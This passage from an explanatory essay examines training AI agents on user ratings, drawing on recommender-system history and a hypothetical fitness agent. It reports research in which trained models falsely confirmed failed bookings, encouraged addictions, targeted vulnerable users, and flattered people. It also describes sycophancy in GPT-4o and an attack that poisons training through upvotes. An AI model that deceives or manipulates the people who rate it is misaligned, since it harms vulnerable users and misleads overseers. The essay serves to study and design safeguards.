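For all these products, employees did much of the work that Silver and Sutton assign to the outer loop. Cursor's engineers rewrote the reward, Meta's researchers chose the weights in theirs, and GitHub's staff added the penalty for comments. Cognition, which makes coding agents, had people try early versions of its bug-finding agent, and considers these testers' judgment more important than the reward function.

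This is partly reassuring, since a person can see that repeated goodbyes are absurd even when they raise the score. But it means these cases provide little evidence that user feedback alone would correct a bad reward. The employees have to know what to look for and have time to look, and at five hours a cycle, Cursor could release four new versions a day. Han and colleagues say their own method, reading replies and measuring their tone, doesn't scale.

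### Learning from edits and delayed replies

A user who corrects the agent's work gives more information than one who clicks thumbs down, because the correction shows what the agent should have done. *Echo* (Dong, Liang et al., 2026) used such corrections to train a code-completion model at Tencent. When the model makes a suggestion, Echo records the code on either side of the gap the user is filling. Once the user moves on, Echo takes whatever is in the gap as the right answer. Another language model shortens the answer to a single suggestion, and a filter removes broken code and passwords.

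Over five months, the share of suggestions that users accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. The team kept changing its methods, so this wasn't a controlled comparison, but a similar increase among outside customers makes the result more convincing. The model's share of all code written rose much less, from 35.2% to 38.3%. Dong and colleagues call both measures "un-gamifiable", but GitHub's experience with acceptance rates makes that hard to accept.

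They recognize that a user's final version may be a quick fix. A fitness agent that learned from edited exercise plans would often have this problem. If users regularly replaced squats with a walk, the agent would learn to suggest the walk, whether those users had bad knees or just disliked squats.

Some feedback arrives only after several more messages. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Synergy*, describe an agent that keeps records of past tasks and reuses the ones that helped. A language model reads the next few messages and scores the agent's work as −1, 0 or 1 on five qualities, including the outcome and whether the agent understood the request. It also estimates its confidence, c, from 0 to 1. For each past record that the agent used, the value of each quality then changes as follows:

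new value = (1 − αc) × old value + αc × score

The learning rate α sets the largest possible change. If α is 0.5 and the old value is 0.5, a score of −1 with a confidence of 0.9 lowers the value to −0.175. With a confidence of 0.2, the same score lowers it only to 0.35. Giving an ambiguous reply less weight is sensible, and the fitness agent's outer loop could do the same with a vague complaint.

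The evidence for Synergy comes only from benchmarks. One model's success rate on 500 programming tasks rose from 63.0% to 82.6%, but the model went through the same tasks 15 times, so part of the gain may come from remembering them. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that rewards may be rarer and noisier in real use. Longer tasks will also make it harder to work out which action led to a reward. Cursor already describes this as a growing difficulty in training Composer.

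### Choices for a builder

The first decision is how much feedback to collect before changing anything. For an 80% chance of detecting a 10% increase in hearts from a base rate of 0.1%, a company needs about 1.6 million messages in each of two groups. For the same chance of detecting a 10% drop in complaints from a base rate of 7%, it needs about 20,000 in each group. A fitness company that sends 30,000 messages a day would need about 110 days to measure the change in hearts, but less than two days for complaints if users answered every message. Both estimates are too low if the same users respond repeatedly. Since a bad reward stays in place while the company waits, frequent signals are useful even when they are less clear than a heart.

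*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, 2025) showed that when a model is trained on votes, one ordinary user can change it for everyone by prompting it to produce a false claim and then upvoting that reply. A builder should therefore limit how much any one account can affect the reward.

An AI judge is a poor substitute for a measure kept out of the reward, such as the monthly stair climb. In some real conversations, only the revision made with the user's complaint fixed the fault. The judge used by Don-Yehiya and colleagues chose that revision in 34% of these cases for the large model and 54% for the small one. Someone should also read a random sample of conversations, including those of users who later left.

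Before releasing a new version, GitHub runs the suggested code and has an AI judge score it. Its own developers and partners then try the model, and finally GitHub tests it live with users. A fitness company could add simulated users with chest pain, an injured knee or an eating disorder, and block any version that gives dangerous advice, even if its ratings are high. It should also turn every cheat it finds into a permanent test. Automatic tests can fit into a five-hour cycle, but a physiotherapist's review of the new advice probably can't, so a fitness agent should have a slower release schedule than a code editor.

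## What recommender systems show about reweighting signals

Social media companies were adjusting the weights on measured signals long before anyone proposed experiential agents. They choose which posts and videos to show a user by predicting clicks, replies and viewing time, all of which they can measure afterward. When users, staff or politicians complain about the results, the companies sometimes change the weights. This is the largest existing case of people correcting a system that optimizes grounded signals. Leaked documents and company blogs have made parts of its history public.

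### How a feed ranks posts

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, explains the usual method in a 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. A fast first step cuts the available posts to a few hundred. For each of these, a trained model predicts how likely the user is to like it, share it, reply to it and so on, mostly from how similar users responded to similar posts. The program then computes a weighted sum:

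score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(share) + w₃ × P(reply) + …

Posts with higher scores appear nearer the top. Engineers set the weights by hand, and the full formula often has hundreds of extra terms, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which draws on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms.

Twitter published its weights in 2023. CSMaP, a social media research center at New York University, reports that, relative to a weight of 1 for a retweet (a share), a like had a weight of 0.5, a reply 27, and a reply that received an answer from the post's author 75. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking a post about a hike, a 1% chance of retweeting it and a 0.5% chance of replying. Multiplying each probability by its weight and adding the results gives the post a score of 0.05 + 0.01 + 0.135 = 0.195.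 An insulting post with a 2% chance of a like, a 0.5% chance of a retweet and a 2% chance of a reply scores 0.01 + 0.005 + 0.54 = 0.555. The insulting post ranks higher, even if the user would reply only to complain. The hike post would rank first only if the weight on replies were below 3.

Twitter's formula also gave a high weight to predicted negative feedback, such as a click on "not interested", according to Narayanan's second essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Twitter, now called X, released newer code in January 2026, according to PPC Land (2026). The xAI documentation still describes the final score as a weighted combination of predicted engagements.

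The fitness agent would write its own messages and plan over months, while a feed makes a huge number of small choices among posts that other people wrote. One bad choice by a feed usually wastes a few seconds of the user's time. Staff also set a feed's weights, whereas users' ratings would adjust the reward in Silver and Sutton's design. Users could have a more direct role in feeds too. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes an experiment that re-ranked people's Twitter feeds with weights from a survey of their own values.

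### Facebook's points for anger

In 2017 Facebook users were posting and commenting less. To encourage them, the company began counting each emoji reaction ("love", "haha", "wow", "sad" or "angry") as five likes. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) traced what happened next through leaked internal documents.

That December, Facebook prepared a broader measure called "meaningful social interactions". Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a CNN report on the same leak, gives the weights: 1 point for a like, 5 for an emoji reaction or a plain reshare, 15 for a reply to an event invitation, and 30 for a substantial comment or message. Facebook then multiplied the total by a number based on how close the two people were, such as 0.3 for strangers. It had surveyed more than 69,000 people about which interactions they found meaningful. But it also used experiments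 that tested which responses led people to post more, and it settled on the weights in just over a month.

The new ranking started in January 2018. Adam Mosseri, then head of the News Feed, said it would make the feed more about connecting with people and "less about consuming media in isolation" (Mosseri, 2018, *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here’s What’s Changing*). Facebook seemed willing to accept less time on the site in exchange, since Fortune (2018) reported that changes to the feed had reduced that time by roughly 5%. An internal review later found that over 2018 the new measure had raised comments, daily use, revenue and time spent on the feed.

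But people also comment on posts that upset them. In a November 2018 memo, staff reported that posts with more negative comments got more clicks, and warned that some publishers would take advantage of this. An internal note from April 2019 recorded complaints from European political parties that the change had pushed them toward negative campaigning. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative. A party's estimate of its own behavior is weak evidence of the size of the effect, but it shows that the people posting to the feed had noticed the weights and adapted to them.

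A more basic fault in the weight on "angry" was that some people clicked "angry" to show that they disliked a post, and each click led Facebook to show more posts of that kind. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, had once encouraged a user to click it for this reason. The effect was the opposite of what Silver and Sutton expect, which is that signs of human concern will lower a harmful reward.

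A Facebook staff member warned early on that favoring controversial posts could let in more spam and abuse. In 2018 the company cut the weight of every emoji reaction from five points to four. In 2019 its data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were unusually likely to contain misinformation or toxic content. Staff proposed lower weights that July, but Facebook dropped the worldwide change at the last minute, and a second attempt later that year also failed. In 2020, after research found that people disliked getting angry reactions on their own posts, the company cut all reactions to 1.5 points. That September it decided to count "angry" as zero. According to a planning document, staff had asked the communications department whether zero or half a point would be easier to defend in public.

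After the change, users saw less misinformation and graphic violence. Their activity on Facebook didn't fall, so the company apparently hadn't needed the weight it had spent three years defending.

Merrill and Oremus also describe a fault that better weights would not have fixed. Facebook could halve the score of a post it judged harmful. A typical score was a few hundred, but scores had no upper limit, and a few posts scored as high as a billion. Half a billion was still enough to put a post at the top. The designer of a fitness reward should therefore test each penalty against the highest score the agent could reach, or cap the score.

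### YouTube's move from clicks to satisfaction

YouTube originally recommended videos that attracted clicks. In 2011 its staff noticed that people often clicked on a video and soon left, for example when a title promised tennis highlights and the video showed a fan talking in a bedroom. On March 15, 2012, the company switched to favoring watch time. In a later history of its recommendations, YouTube says views immediately fell by 20%. Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* reports that staff accepted the drop because just as many people were visiting and watch time was rising.

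This correction also suited the business. In a 2012 post explaining the switch to watch time, YouTube says that more viewing is a sign of happier viewers and brings more opportunities for revenue. But people can watch for hours and regret it. Arab News' *YouTube sharpens how it recommends videos despite fears of isolating users* (2017) reports that Jim McFadden, a YouTube engineer, worried that many users felt their nightly viewing was a waste. In January 2017, almost five years after the switch, YouTube added a signal based on surveys of nearly 10% of its users.

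YouTube's surveys ask viewers to rate videos, in one version from one to five stars. Time spent on a video counts as "valued watchtime" only if the viewer rates the video four or five stars. Since most viewers never answer, YouTube trains a model to predict the missing ratings and tests it on real answers held out of training. This setup is close to Silver and Sutton's outer loop.

The ratings created a new problem. If a viewer said that a video calling the moon landing a hoax was among the best of the week, the system would recommend it more widely, as YouTube executives acknowledged in November 2017. In January 2019 YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer such videos and use human evaluators to help identify them. The time US non-subscribers spent watching these videos through recommendations later fell by 70%. The change depended on people who disagreed with the satisfied viewers'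 ratings, since those viewers had no reason to ask for it.

That same year, the company would not tell Fortune (2019) whether it had abandoned watch time. Its help pages now list the algorithm's two goals as helping viewers find videos they want to watch and satisfying them in the long term (YouTube).

### What people choose and what they say they want

Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which they infer from what people do, from stated preferences, which people give when asked. A user who opens every late-night message from the fitness agent reveals a preference for such messages, but might say they would rather sleep.

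Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared the two on Twitter. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets chosen by Twitter's algorithm and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then answered questions about every tweet, in random order. The table gives the algorithm's effect compared with the most recent tweets, in standard deviations.

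| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets only |
|---|---|---|
| Author's anger | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Reader's anger | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Partisanship | – | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the other political side | – | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other side | – | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Twitter's algorithm did slightly better than a simple list of recent tweets at choosing what people said they wanted, but worse when the tweets were about politics. Twitter's internal tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm, so time spent was a misleading measure of what they thought of the political tweets. The comparison covers a single moment, and the participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole. But each person judged both sets of tweets, so the makeup of the sample can't explain the gap between the two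 sets.

Milli and colleagues also re-ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by that person's stated preferences. The re-ranked feed was less angry and less partisan, mainly because it dropped tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. The share of tweets attacking the other side stayed about the same. With a larger pool of tweets, the ranking might have included civil ones from the other side. But an outer loop that followed these ratings faithfully could produce a feed that people liked better because it contained fewer challenges to their views.

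*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, offers a theory of why user behavior can mislead a platform even when it wants to serve its users. In the paper's model, users have inconsistent preferences, so what they choose in the moment can conflict with what they want, and the platform sees only their engagement. More engagement makes users happier for some kinds of content and less happy for others, and the platform can't tell which from engagement alone.

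The model also produces users who watch more and more and then quit abruptly. For example, suppose each minute on an app lowers a user's well-being by 0.1 points, and a 20-minute session brings 6 points of enjoyment, for a net gain of 4. A more tempting feed stretches the session to 40 minutes and the enjoyment to 7, for a net gain of 3. At 60 minutes, the enjoyment is 7.5 and the net gain is 1.5. At 80 minutes, the enjoyment is 7.8, so the user is slightly worse off than without the app and deletes it. Until then, the company sees viewing time rise at every step.

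### Buttons that few people press

Feeds usually let people complain directly, with buttons such as "dislike" or "not interested". Cunningham and colleagues report that on most platforms, at most a few percent of users use controls other than following accounts. Low use doesn't mean that everyone else is content. According to an internal Meta document quoted in a 2023 lawsuit by Massachusetts, 0.72% of people hid the number of likes on posts when they had to turn the setting on, but 35% left it on when it was the default.

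The buttons may also have little effect when people press them. Mozilla's *Does this button work?* describes a randomized experiment on YouTube's controls, with data from 22,722 volunteers who installed a browser extension that let them reject videos. Mozilla then counted later recommendations of similar videos, using research assistants and a trained model to judge similarity.

| Control | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
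|---|---|
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% |
| "Remove from watch history" | 29% |
| "Dislike" | 12% |
| "Not interested" | 11% |

In one case, a user removed a video about a grandmother who ate raw cookie dough from their history, and videos in the same style were still appearing three months later. Some of these failures may be measurement errors, because a person who rejects one medical video may be glad to see another. Mozilla was also campaigning for stronger controls, and its volunteers had chosen to join a study of bad recommendations. Even so, the random assignment makes it hard to dismiss the finding that the "not interested" button, which is meant to prevent unwanted recommendations, had only a weak effect.

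The fitness agent could easily have the same fault. If one user's complaint about early messages is only one of thousands of entries in a shared reward, the agent may keep sending that user early messages. The user will then learn that complaining is useless, and the company will see fewer complaints.

### Whether ranking changes people

Feedback is also harder to interpret if the feed changes what people want. Recommenders trained for long-run engagement have an incentive to shift users toward preferences that are easier to satisfy. In simulations published in 2022, Micah Carroll and colleagues found that limiting how far preferences could shift prevented this while keeping users engaged.

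Evidence from real feeds suggests that the average effect on attitudes is small. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) report one of the longest tests, a six-month experiment around the 2024 US election that used a browser extension on Facebook, Reddit and X. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to keep their normal feeds or see one of five alternatives. Some alternatives favored posts with qualities such as curiosity and compassion, and one added news from a range of reliable sources.

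Averaged over all five, the new feeds narrowed the gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other party by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. An earlier ten-day experiment on X by Piccardi and colleagues, published in *Science* in 2025, found a change of 2.1 points. The effect is probably real, since the two experiments agree, but the newer one is not very strong evidence on its own. It had ten main outcomes, and the effect on its index of polarization was only 0.027 standard deviations, significant at the 5% level.

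Other experiments found no such change. Facebook and Instagram switched some users to a mostly chronological feed in 2020 without a detectable effect on polarization. A 2026 study in *Nature* by Gauthier and colleagues, which switched people between X's algorithmic and chronological feeds, found mixed effects on political opinions and none on hostility between parties. All these experiments changed what some users saw while publishers and politicians kept writing for the ordinary algorithm, so they can't measure an effect like the one the Polish party described.

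Stray and colleagues also found that people with the new feeds reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.038 standard deviations. Adding news reduced polarization by 0.044 standard deviations but worsened reported experience by 0.068. An outer loop that followed users' reported experiences would probably have removed the news, even though it reduced polarization.

### When reweighting worked

Changing the weights has also helped users, sometimes without hurting the company. In 2015 YouTube began demoting sensational, tabloid-style videos. After three weeks, watch time had fallen by 0.5%. After about three months, it had recovered and was higher than for users whose feeds had not changed.

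Facebook ran a longer test in the opposite direction. It showed a random group of users a feed with fewer penalties for clickbait and other low-quality posts. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active than everyone else. Cunningham and colleagues report that companies typically test a ranking change for only one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it. A company that relied on such a test could easily have rejected YouTube's change and adopted Facebook's worse feed.

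Even rare complaints can be useful. Facebook found that people used negative reactions only about 0.5% as often as positive ones. But when it trained a model to predict dislikes and used the predictions in ranking, survey answers on whether posts were worth people's time improved by 3.3%, and inflammatory viral content fell by 8% to 10%. In a separate 15-day test, ranking political posts partly by predicted answers to the "worth your time" question cut views of misinformation by 12%.

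The evidence that surveys keep people coming back is weaker. Several companies at the workshop said that at least one of their survey models was linked to long-term retention, but none had published clear evidence of this. Survey answers are also hard to predict. One company reported a typical correlation of 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions accounted for about 4% of the variation. Such predictions may still be useful when averaged over millions of people, but a fitness agent would need much better ones to tell whether a particular user was unhappy.

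Users would not necessarily be better off without ranking either. When Facebook and Instagram tried mostly chronological feeds in 2020, people spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram. The share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. The ordinary ranking included penalties for low-quality content, which the chronological feeds lacked.

### Slow decisions and lost revenue

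The histories give some idea of how long a correction can take after somebody inside the company knows about the problem.

| Problem | Known by | Correction | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube: clicks on videos that people abandon | 2011 | March 2012 | Up to 15 months |
| YouTube: satisfied viewers of false videos | November 2017 | January 2019 | At least 14 months |
| Facebook: "angry" raises a post's score | Soon after the 2017 launch | September 2020 | About three years |
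| Facebook: comments and shares reward divisive political posts | April 2019 | 2021 | About two years |

In the last case, Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to rank political posts. These delays are probably longer than usual, because journalists and whistleblowers have more reason to publicize a serious failure than one that was fixed in a week. But very little of the delay was technical. Engineers can change a number in a formula in an afternoon, and Facebook's staff had the evidence and a proposal more than a year before the company cut the weight of the "angry" reaction to zero. Cursor's five-hour training cycle would not have shortened the delay, since people still had to agree that the reward was wrong.

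Part of the delay is financial. Another essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that companies tune feeds for session length and return visits because they can sell that attention to advertisers. In 2017, viewing time was still YouTube's chief goal, even after it had added satisfaction surveys. Acting on a complaint in a way that reduces viewing time could therefore also reduce revenue. But revenue can't be the whole explanation, because activity didn't fall when Facebook removed the weight on "angry". A Facebook staff member later attributed the delay to caution, writing that the company was reluctant to treat some emotions differently from others.

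A company selling a fitness agent by subscription would have somewhat better incentives than one selling advertisements, because users who get nothing from the agent can cancel. The company would still be tempted to keep a reward that raised renewals while tiring people out. Before launch, it could name someone outside the sales team with the authority to change the reward, and set a level of knee pain or lost sleep at which that person must act. Unless the old reward is known to be harmful, the company could also keep a small group of users on it for up to two years after each major change, since in Facebook's test the feed with fewer penalties for clickbait looked better after one month but worse after two years.

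## Checking whether the agent manipulates the users who rate it

Unlike a feed, the fitness agent writes its own messages to a user whose habits and worries it has recorded for months. The same user then rates the agent. Training strengthens whatever behavior came before a high rating, and the rating doesn't show why the user gave it.

Suppose the user had a bad month, with fewer steps and a higher resting heart rate. The agent could earn a rating of five by finding a plan that works better. It could also earn the same rating by praising the user's dedication, leaving the heart-rate chart out of the weekly summary, or persuading the user that climbing stairs was never that important. If some summaries happen to omit the chart and get slightly better ratings, training will make the omission more common, even if the agent never planned to deceive anyone.

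### Training on simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when a language model trains on ratings like these. The experiments started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, and another language model rated its replies from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. The top sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down. A training method called KTO then made the model more likely to give replies like those in the top group and less likely to give replies like those in the bottom group. The next round began with the updated model.

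| Setting | The simulated user | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Struggles with a habit such as gambling and wants to hear that it is fine | To encourage the habit |
| Booking | Wants a ticket, room or table, but the booking tool fails out of sight | To hide the failure |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | To leave out the risks |
| Politics | Asks a question that reveals a political opinion | To agree, however extreme the opinion |

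The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds and then grew more extreme. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery habit was thinking of taking medicines from work and selling them to buy tickets. The trained model called the plan clever and described the theft as a loan.

In the booking setting, users tended to give low ratings when the model admitted an error. The model learned to say the booking had gone through, which worked because users gave their ratings before they could turn up at the hotel. Sometimes it acted as if there had been no error and asked for more details. It also learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such bad weather.

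### Targeting 2% of users

Most people in therapy would probably not reward a chatbot for encouraging their addiction, so Williams and colleagues reran the therapy setting with a mixture of users, most of whom rated sound advice highly. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to identify those users and give it to them, while giving nearly everyone else good advice.

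A hypothetical example shows how an agent can raise its average rating by manipulating only susceptible users. Suppose ordinary users rate sound advice 8 and encouragement 2, while susceptible users rate sound advice 4 and encouragement 9. If 2% of users are susceptible, the average rating is 7.92 when everyone gets sound advice and 2.14 when everyone gets encouragement. If only the susceptible users get encouragement, the average is 8.02, so the company would see a rise of 0.1 points over giving everyone sound advice.

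In the main version of this experiment, the model received notes describing the susceptible users as gullible or dependent. But it didn't need such an obvious cue. When the only difference in the notes was that susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue, the model learned the harmful behavior even faster. In another version, both groups opened with identical messages, so the model had to tell them apart by their replies. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with the others.

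### Fixes that failed

Williams and colleagues tried mixing standard safety examples into the training. This barely reduced the harmful behavior in therapy conversations, even when the examples made up as much as three quarters of the data. It did improve the model's scores on public safety tests, which would make the model look safer than it was. Even without those examples, the problem didn't show up reliably in the test scores. Training on user ratings often left scores for sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) and toxicity unchanged, and when 2% of users were susceptible to manipulation, the trained model scored the same as the original.

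They also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. This helped in some settings, but in the booking setting the model stopped inventing confirmations and instead talked more users out of booking. The filter's instructions had even explained that users couldn't see the failed booking and that hiding it would be deceptive. A false confirmation is easy to check, but a remark about the weather that discourages booking is harder to judge because it could be good advice.

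Reading the model's reasoning might not help much either. When the researchers had the trained model write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

### How much the simulation proves

These experiments can't show how often real users would be manipulated. The researchers set the booking tool to fail every time and arranged for people who took the harmful advice to have a good experience afterward. The susceptible users also rewarded bad advice much more reliably than real people probably would. If users rate 0.6% of replies, as at Google, a million replies bring 6,000 ratings, and 2% of users would account for about 120 of them. An agent would learn to target those users more slowly from so little data, though a company with hundreds of millions of users could collect enough.

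The experiments show that ordinary training will produce manipulative behavior if some raters reward it. The same happened with Google's Gemma-2 models, including one more than three times as large as the Llama model. All of these models are far weaker than those of late 2026. Williams and colleagues expect better training methods to make the problem worse. That is plausible, but their attempts to train over conversations of up to ten steps were unstable and didn't produce noticeably more harm.

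Later work has found parts of the same pattern outside the simulation. Sharma and colleagues analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. About 0.08% carried a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs, and about one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. The risk rose with the user's vulnerability. They also found that users approved of potentially distorting conversations more often than average. This suggests that real users sometimes reward the behavior, though it doesn't show that training on ratings caused it.

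Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models as customer-service assistants with a hidden sales goal in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*. Fourteen pushed the goal, and 12 used the customer's distress or money trouble to do it. The remaining model, OpenAI's recent GPT-6.1 Sol, pushed the goal in at most 2.1% of replies. In one example, a customer who said money was tight had to choose between a $420 refund and a $150 travel voucher. With no sales goal, the model recommended the refund all 20 times. When told to promote the voucher, it cited the customer's tight budget as a reason to take it. The models were instructed to pursue the goal, so these tests don't show that training on ratings would teach the same behavior. They do show that many models can already use a customer's vulnerability to sell something, and training on ratings could strengthen that behavior.

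### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI thinks the ratings probably amplified the problem, but it had changed several things at once and couldn't say how much each contributed.

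The update generally did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. In a live trial, the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the users' approval, and it released the model.

The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone the next day. Staff watched early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see something was wrong. Late that night they changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

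OpenAI withdrew a bad update within about five days of its first release, much faster than Facebook and YouTube made their corrections. This is good evidence for Silver and Sutton's claim that people can correct a reward after it goes wrong. But users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had helped to cause the problem, and the live trial, which also used them, had failed to catch it. Employees corrected it after looking at a wider range of evidence, and they had an older version ready to restore. The flattery was also obvious, and the product had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If the update had flattered only one user in fifty, OpenAI might not have noticed within five days.

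OpenAI has since said it will treat problems with a model's behavior as grounds for blocking a release, even when live trials look good. It also planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

### How people rate a flatterer

Experiments with people suggest that the users in OpenAI's trial were behaving normally. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 1,605 people to imagine themselves in a conflict where an online community had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or criticized them. Another 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either sided with them or criticized them.

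People who heard they were right believed it more strongly, by 25% in the live chats and by 43% and 62% in the two experiments with imagined conflicts. They were also less willing to apologize or put things right, by 10% in the live chats and by 21% and 28% in the other two experiments. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who read criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who read flattery.

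Participants rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the flattering chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. Some called the chatbot objective or fair. Telling people that a reply came from an AI rather than a person lowered their opinion of the reply but didn't reduce its effect on their judgment.

The experiments compared flattery with criticism and included no neutral reply, so some of the difference may come from people's reaction to being criticized. They also measured what Americans said they intended to do after a single conversation. Still, the higher ratings matter most for an outer loop. A fitness agent that told its user that skipping a week was the right decision would probably be rated higher than one that disagreed.

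People can also fail to notice when an adviser is working against them. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) describes a randomized trial with 233 people, some of whom consulted an AI adviser with a hidden objective. According to Jiang and colleagues' summary, these participants' odds of choosing the worse option rose five- to eightfold, but they still rated the adviser as helpful. Giving the adviser established manipulation techniques did no more harm than giving it the hidden objective alone, so a test that only looks for known techniques could miss most of the harm.

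### Which version of the user to satisfy

When the agent changes what the user wants, it is harder to say what has gone wrong than in the earlier cases, where the user was mistaken about something such as a booking or who was to blame for a quarrel. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Alice, who asks an assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for junk food. The assistant finds that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than nagging her. In the end she eats badly, feels no guilt and is truly satisfied. Her ratings are honest, but she would have been horrified by this outcome when she made her original request.

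In another example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, and seeing them makes him like them. Bob values the first one at −100 and each later one at +100. If doing nothing is worth zero, showing him two totals zero and showing him three totals +100. An agent that adds up Bob's reactions as they happen, and plans at least three steps ahead, will turn him into a conspiracy theorist.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of whose judgment the agent should serve.

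| Whose judgment counts | Attraction | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The user at each moment | The person living through it judges it | Rewards making the user easier to please |
| The user at the end | People often judge better in hindsight | Permits any influence that the final user approves of |
| The user at the start | Ignores later changes of mind | Can lock in early mistakes |
| The user as they would have become without the agent | Allows natural change | Gives up on helping the user's values improve further |
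| The user at each moment, if the agent leaves their preferences as they would have been | Rules out influence | May leave the agent almost nothing to do |
| The user now, looking only one step ahead | Removes the payoff from slow influence | Weaker agent, and clickbait still pays |
| One version of the user, chosen as correct | Clear once chosen | Somebody has to choose |
| Every version, if none would prefer to be without the agent | Allows influence that all of them accept | May permit only doing nothing |

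The weekly ratings in Silver and Sutton's design are closest to the first answer, because users judge each week by what they want at the time. Serving the user as they were at the start is not necessarily safer. Carroll and colleagues give a counterexample, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man wants above all to be a poet, so his assistant pushes him to become one. He becomes a poet and hates the life, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because his earlier self wanted it.

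A ban on changing preferences wouldn't suit a fitness agent either, since a good one might try to make a reluctant user enjoy exercise. Mathematically, this could look just like what happened to Bob. Most people would welcome the fitness agent's change and object to Bob's, but the difference depends on facts about health and truth that the ratings don't contain.

Carroll and colleagues doubt that any single definition will work everywhere, but note that people manage to help one another acceptably without one. A designer could roughly follow the last answer in the table by asking new users which changes they would welcome. A user might allow the agent to make running more appealing but forbid it to talk them out of seeing a doctor. If the user later wanted to lift that restriction, the agent could wait a week and leave discussing it to a human staff member. This would sometimes frustrate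 a user who had sincerely changed their mind. Users also can't list every kind of influence in advance.

### A test plan for the fitness agent

The designer needs two versions of the agent, one from before training on ratings and one from after. The tests should begin with simulated users, so that nobody gets hurt. Jiang and colleagues provide a useful method for varying vulnerability. They wrote pairs of customer messages that differed in one sentence, such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now" and "Money is not an issue for me right now." For the fitness agent, the pairs could cover loneliness, anxiety about weight or a history of overtraining. Reviewers then count how often the agent uses the user's situation to push a plan or discourage outside advice, and calculate

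targeting = (after − before, vulnerable users) − (after − before, other users)

If the rate rises from 2% to 9% for vulnerable users and from 2% to 4% for the others, the targeting effect is 7 − 2 = 5 percentage points. In the nine open models that Jiang and colleagues tested, adding a sales goal produced a targeting effect of 6.7 points for customers in distress and 10.4 points for those with money trouble. The effect was negative for customers who said they knew little about the subject, so a designer shouldn't assume that an agent will treat every weakness the same way.

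Automatic detectors can help reviewers but can't replace them. Jiang and colleagues trained detectors that recognized exploitative sales pushes with 79% accuracy, while general-purpose AI judges averaged at most 62%. The trained detectors did worse on kinds of vulnerability they weren't trained on. Suppose a detector is right 79% of the time about both harmful and harmless messages, and 1% of the agent's messages are harmful. Out of 10,000 messages, it would correctly flag 79 harmful ones and wrongly flag 2,079 harmless ones.

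Once the agent has real users, the designer should compare their immediate ratings with later ones. A user could rate a plan on the day it arrives and again eight weeks later, after seeing their stair-climb times and pain reports. A large drop between the two ratings would suggest that the agent had oversold the plan. *RLHS* (2025) supports waiting for the later rating. In its simulations and experiments with people, AI consultants served users better when trained on ratings from people who had first seen a simulated outcome.

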